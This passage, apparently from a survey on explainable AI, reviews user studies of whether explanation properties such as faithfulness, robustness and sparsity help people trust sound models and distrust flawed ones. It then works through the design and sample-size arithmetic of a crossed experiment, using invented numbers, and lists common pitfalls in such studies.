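None of these studies measured trust in a model. Nguyen and colleagues came closest, because accepting or rejecting a label is a form of reliance. Colin and colleagues measured how well people could predict a classifier, Biessmann and Refiano measured recognition, and the other two studies mainly collected opinions. Together the studies are good evidence against replacing human studies with automatic scores, but they can't show which scores, if any, predict warranted trust.

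### Varying faithfulness and robustness

In *Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues showed 30 people a model's predictions of students' grades, with charts based on LIME or SHAP, and asked about trust. To vary faithfulness, they edited the charts by hand to match or contradict a separate measure of which features mattered to the model. To vary robustness, they made the charts change a little or a lot after small changes to a student's data.

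Neither faithfulness nor robustness significantly affected stated trust. People scored higher on the behavioural measure with explanations than without them. Their scores were equally high whether or not the explanations were faithful, but higher when the explanations were robust, which the researchers interpret as more trust.

But the study's behavioural measure was the share of *appropriate* decisions people made when predicting grades for new students, so it measured performance rather than trust. Unstable charts may simply have made the task harder. The instructions also told people to use the true importance of the features, which could explain why misleading charts did no harm. Because the study used only one model, it couldn't show whether anyone's trust was warranted.

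### Simulating users before recruiting people

Researchers have proposed more than 100 formulas for properties of explanations, far too many to test on people. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggest using simulation to find out which properties a task needs, then running a human study on those alone. Their procedure has five steps:

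1. Choose a task, some functions to stand in for AI models, and the properties to compare.
2. Construct explanations that have each property.
3. Train a simple program to do the task with each kind of explanation, and test it on new cases.
4. Pick the conditions in which the kind of explanation made a difference, and check that the difference survives with as few examples as a person could work through.
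5. Run those conditions with people.

Step 2 is what separates this from a contest between named methods. Each explanation is a list of feature weights w, which the researchers choose by solving

minimise unfaithfulness(w), subject to the required property holding exactly

They did this for *sparse* explanations, which use few features, for *robust* ones, which don't change between similar inputs, and for explanations that were both. Each of these was as faithful as its required properties allowed. A fourth kind had no required property and was as faithful as possible.

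The simulated user was a decision tree at most two levels deep, which learned from ten examples and saw numbers rounded to one significant figure. To imitate someone with limited attention, a second version could use only the two largest weights when working out an answer. Combining the two versions with three tasks and three artificial functions gave 18 conditions.

The best property depended on the task. Faithful explanations were best for checking whether a model had used a forbidden feature, because a sparse explanation would leave out a feature whose weight might be only 0.05. Robust explanations were best for "what if" questions about a function that rose and fell locally around a steady trend, because a faithful explanation described the local rise or fall and missed the trend. For predicting the model's output, sparse and faithful explanations did equally well, except that sparse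 ones were better when the user had limited attention.

Nofshin and colleagues tested four of the 18 conditions with people, using time pressure to limit attention in one of them. The simulation had predicted 17 differences between kinds of explanation, and seven held. All three predictions about forbidden features held, but none of the five about people under time pressure did. With only about ten people per group, many of the failures could be due to chance.

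The researchers also report that 13 of the 17 differences held among the better-performing half of each group. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because selecting people by their scores removes those the explanations didn't help and reduces the variation within each group, which makes differences easier to detect.

This study measured accuracy and deliberately excluded trust. People diagnosed imaginary aliens with advice from an "alien researcher" so that their attitudes to AI wouldn't affect the results. The simulation also excludes trust, because a decision tree has no trust that the presence of an explanation could raise or an unexpected highlight could lower.

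In research on trust, simulation is therefore suited to studying what explanations reveal about a model. A researcher could train a program to tell sound models from flawed ones by their explanations, and drop any property of the explanations that never helps the program. But the program may lack knowledge that people have, such as that snow isn't part of a wolf.

### Measuring both links

He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, tested both links for single answers. They studied models that answer questions about images and explain their answers, and imagined users who can't see the image, such as blind people. For each explanation they calculated two scores:

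- *Visual fidelity* is the share of the explanation's claims about the image that a second model confirms.
- *Contrastiveness* is how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer compared with the alternatives.

In one example, a model answered "noon" for a photograph taken in the afternoon. A check confirmed half of the claims in its explanation, so visual fidelity was 0.50. The explanation supported "noon" with a probability of 0.98, but it also supported "afternoon" with 0.72 and "morning" with 0.01. Contrastiveness was therefore 0.98/1.71, or 0.57, and the product of the two scores was about 0.29.

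On average, this product was 0.16 higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A score for how well explanations fit common sense differed by only 0.01 between the two groups. The researchers then asked people who couldn't see the image to judge whether answers were right. Showing the product beside the explanation raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and lowered the rate at which they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points.

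This is encouraging because a property that varied with correctness also made people's judgements more accurate. But people benefited from a number attached to the explanation, not from the explanation itself, and calculating it required another model that could see the image. The product also didn't work for GPT-4o's answers to questions from blind users, where it tended to be lower when the answer was right, though not significantly.

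### Crossing the model with the explanation

To test both links for whole models, a study has to independently vary whether the model is sound or flawed and one property of the explanation. Most studies vary only one of these. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), for example, varies how much reassuring but incomplete detail people see, such as accuracy statistics, but every participant judges a biased model. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* compares types of explanation without varying the model's accuracy, and acknowledges that varying it is necessary to tell whether the measured trust was warranted. Papenmeier and colleagues varied both, combining each of three classifiers with each of three explanation conditions, but their study has some of the problems described below.

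The simplest version has four groups, or cells. Half of the participants judge sound models and half judge flawed ones, matched as described earlier. Within each half, people see explanations with either a low or high level of the property. Everyone then says whether they would trust the model with a task that has something at stake. One useful way to create a stake, used in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, is to pay people a bonus for accurately estimating the AI's quality, so that neither high nor low trust is rewarded in itself.

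The following numbers are invented. Suppose methods A and B differ only in the property under test.

| | Trust sound models (%) | Trust flawed models (%) | Average trust (%) | Separation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 70 | 65 | 67.5 | 5 |
| Method B | 62 | 40 | 51 | 22 |

People who use B trust sound models 22 percentage points more often than flawed ones, while people who use A trust flawed models almost as often as sound ones. If half of all models are sound, people correctly decide whether to trust a model 61% of the time with B and 52.5% with A. A would still look better in a study that measured only average trust.

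The result to test is the difference between the two separations, D = 22 − 5 = 17 points. If each person makes one yes-or-no judgement, the number of people needed in each cell is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · Σ p(1 − p) / D²

where p is the share of people in a cell who trust the model, and the sum runs over all four cells. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96, and for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, z₂ is 0.84. The sum is

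0.70 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35 + 0.62 × 0.38 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.9131

so that

n = 2.80² × 0.9131 / 0.17² ≈ 248

The study therefore needs about 992 people in all, far more than most of the experiments described so far had. Detecting a difference half as large would take roughly four times as many.

Testing each method separately takes fewer people, but it doesn't test the difference between the methods. Detecting B's separation of 22 points takes only 78 people per cell. In a study of that size, B's separation would probably be significant and A's would probably not be, so the researchers might conclude that B is better. Even if they tested the difference, they would have only about a one in three chance of detecting it.

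Asking each person for several judgements reduces the number of people needed, but not proportionally, because some people are more trusting than others. If each person judges four models in the same cell, and the correlation between one person's judgements is 0.2, the study needs 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 times as many judgements as it would with one per person, or about 100 people per cell. Having each person judge both sound and flawed models would cancel out differences in how trusting people are, but comparing the models may reveal flaws that people would miss in ordinary use. *Trust Me on This* has this limitation because it showed responses in pairs.

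If neither method helps people tell the models apart, the researchers need to know whether the explanations failed to reveal the flaw or people missed it. To find out, they can ask a judge who knows the flaw to look for evidence of it in the explanations, as *AuditBench* did with its tools.

### How such a study goes wrong

A common problem is that *other properties change along with the one under test*. Researchers can spot this by checking whether the two sets of explanations also differ in length, in the number of highlights or in how sensible they look. The random highlights in the experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues had this problem, and so did the classifiers, which differed in more than accuracy. The most and least accurate were neural networks, while the middle one was a simpler model that used a different method to choose its highlights. Researchers should measure every property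 they can on the explanations people will see, and adjust the explanations until only the property under test differs.

Another mistake is *using a single model in each condition*. It can be spotted when a paper reports hundreds of participants but only one sound model and one flawed one. In the invented example, chance differences between people give D a standard error of about 6 points. Suppose trust in each cell also varies with a standard deviation of 6 points depending on which model the researchers used. With one model per cell, the true standard error is about 13 points, and recruiting more people can't bring it below 12. With ten models per cell, it is about 7.

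Sometimes people can see a model's flaw without an explanation. In that case, people who see no explanation already trust the flawed models less than the sound ones. This was clearly true of the worst of Papenmeier and colleagues' classifiers. One remedy is to show only cases in which the sound and flawed models give the same answer. *Grad-CAM* did this when it compared two networks.

Detecting that problem requires a group that sees no explanation, but many studies compare explanations only with each other. Suppose that, without explanations, people in the invented example would trust 60% of sound models and 35% of flawed ones, a separation of 25 points. B's separation of 22 points would then mean that it made people slightly worse at telling the models apart, and A would have made them much worse. Adding this group for both sound and flawed models brings the total to 1,488 people. A further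 group with uninformative explanations, like the one Colin and colleagues included, would control for the mere presence of an explanation.
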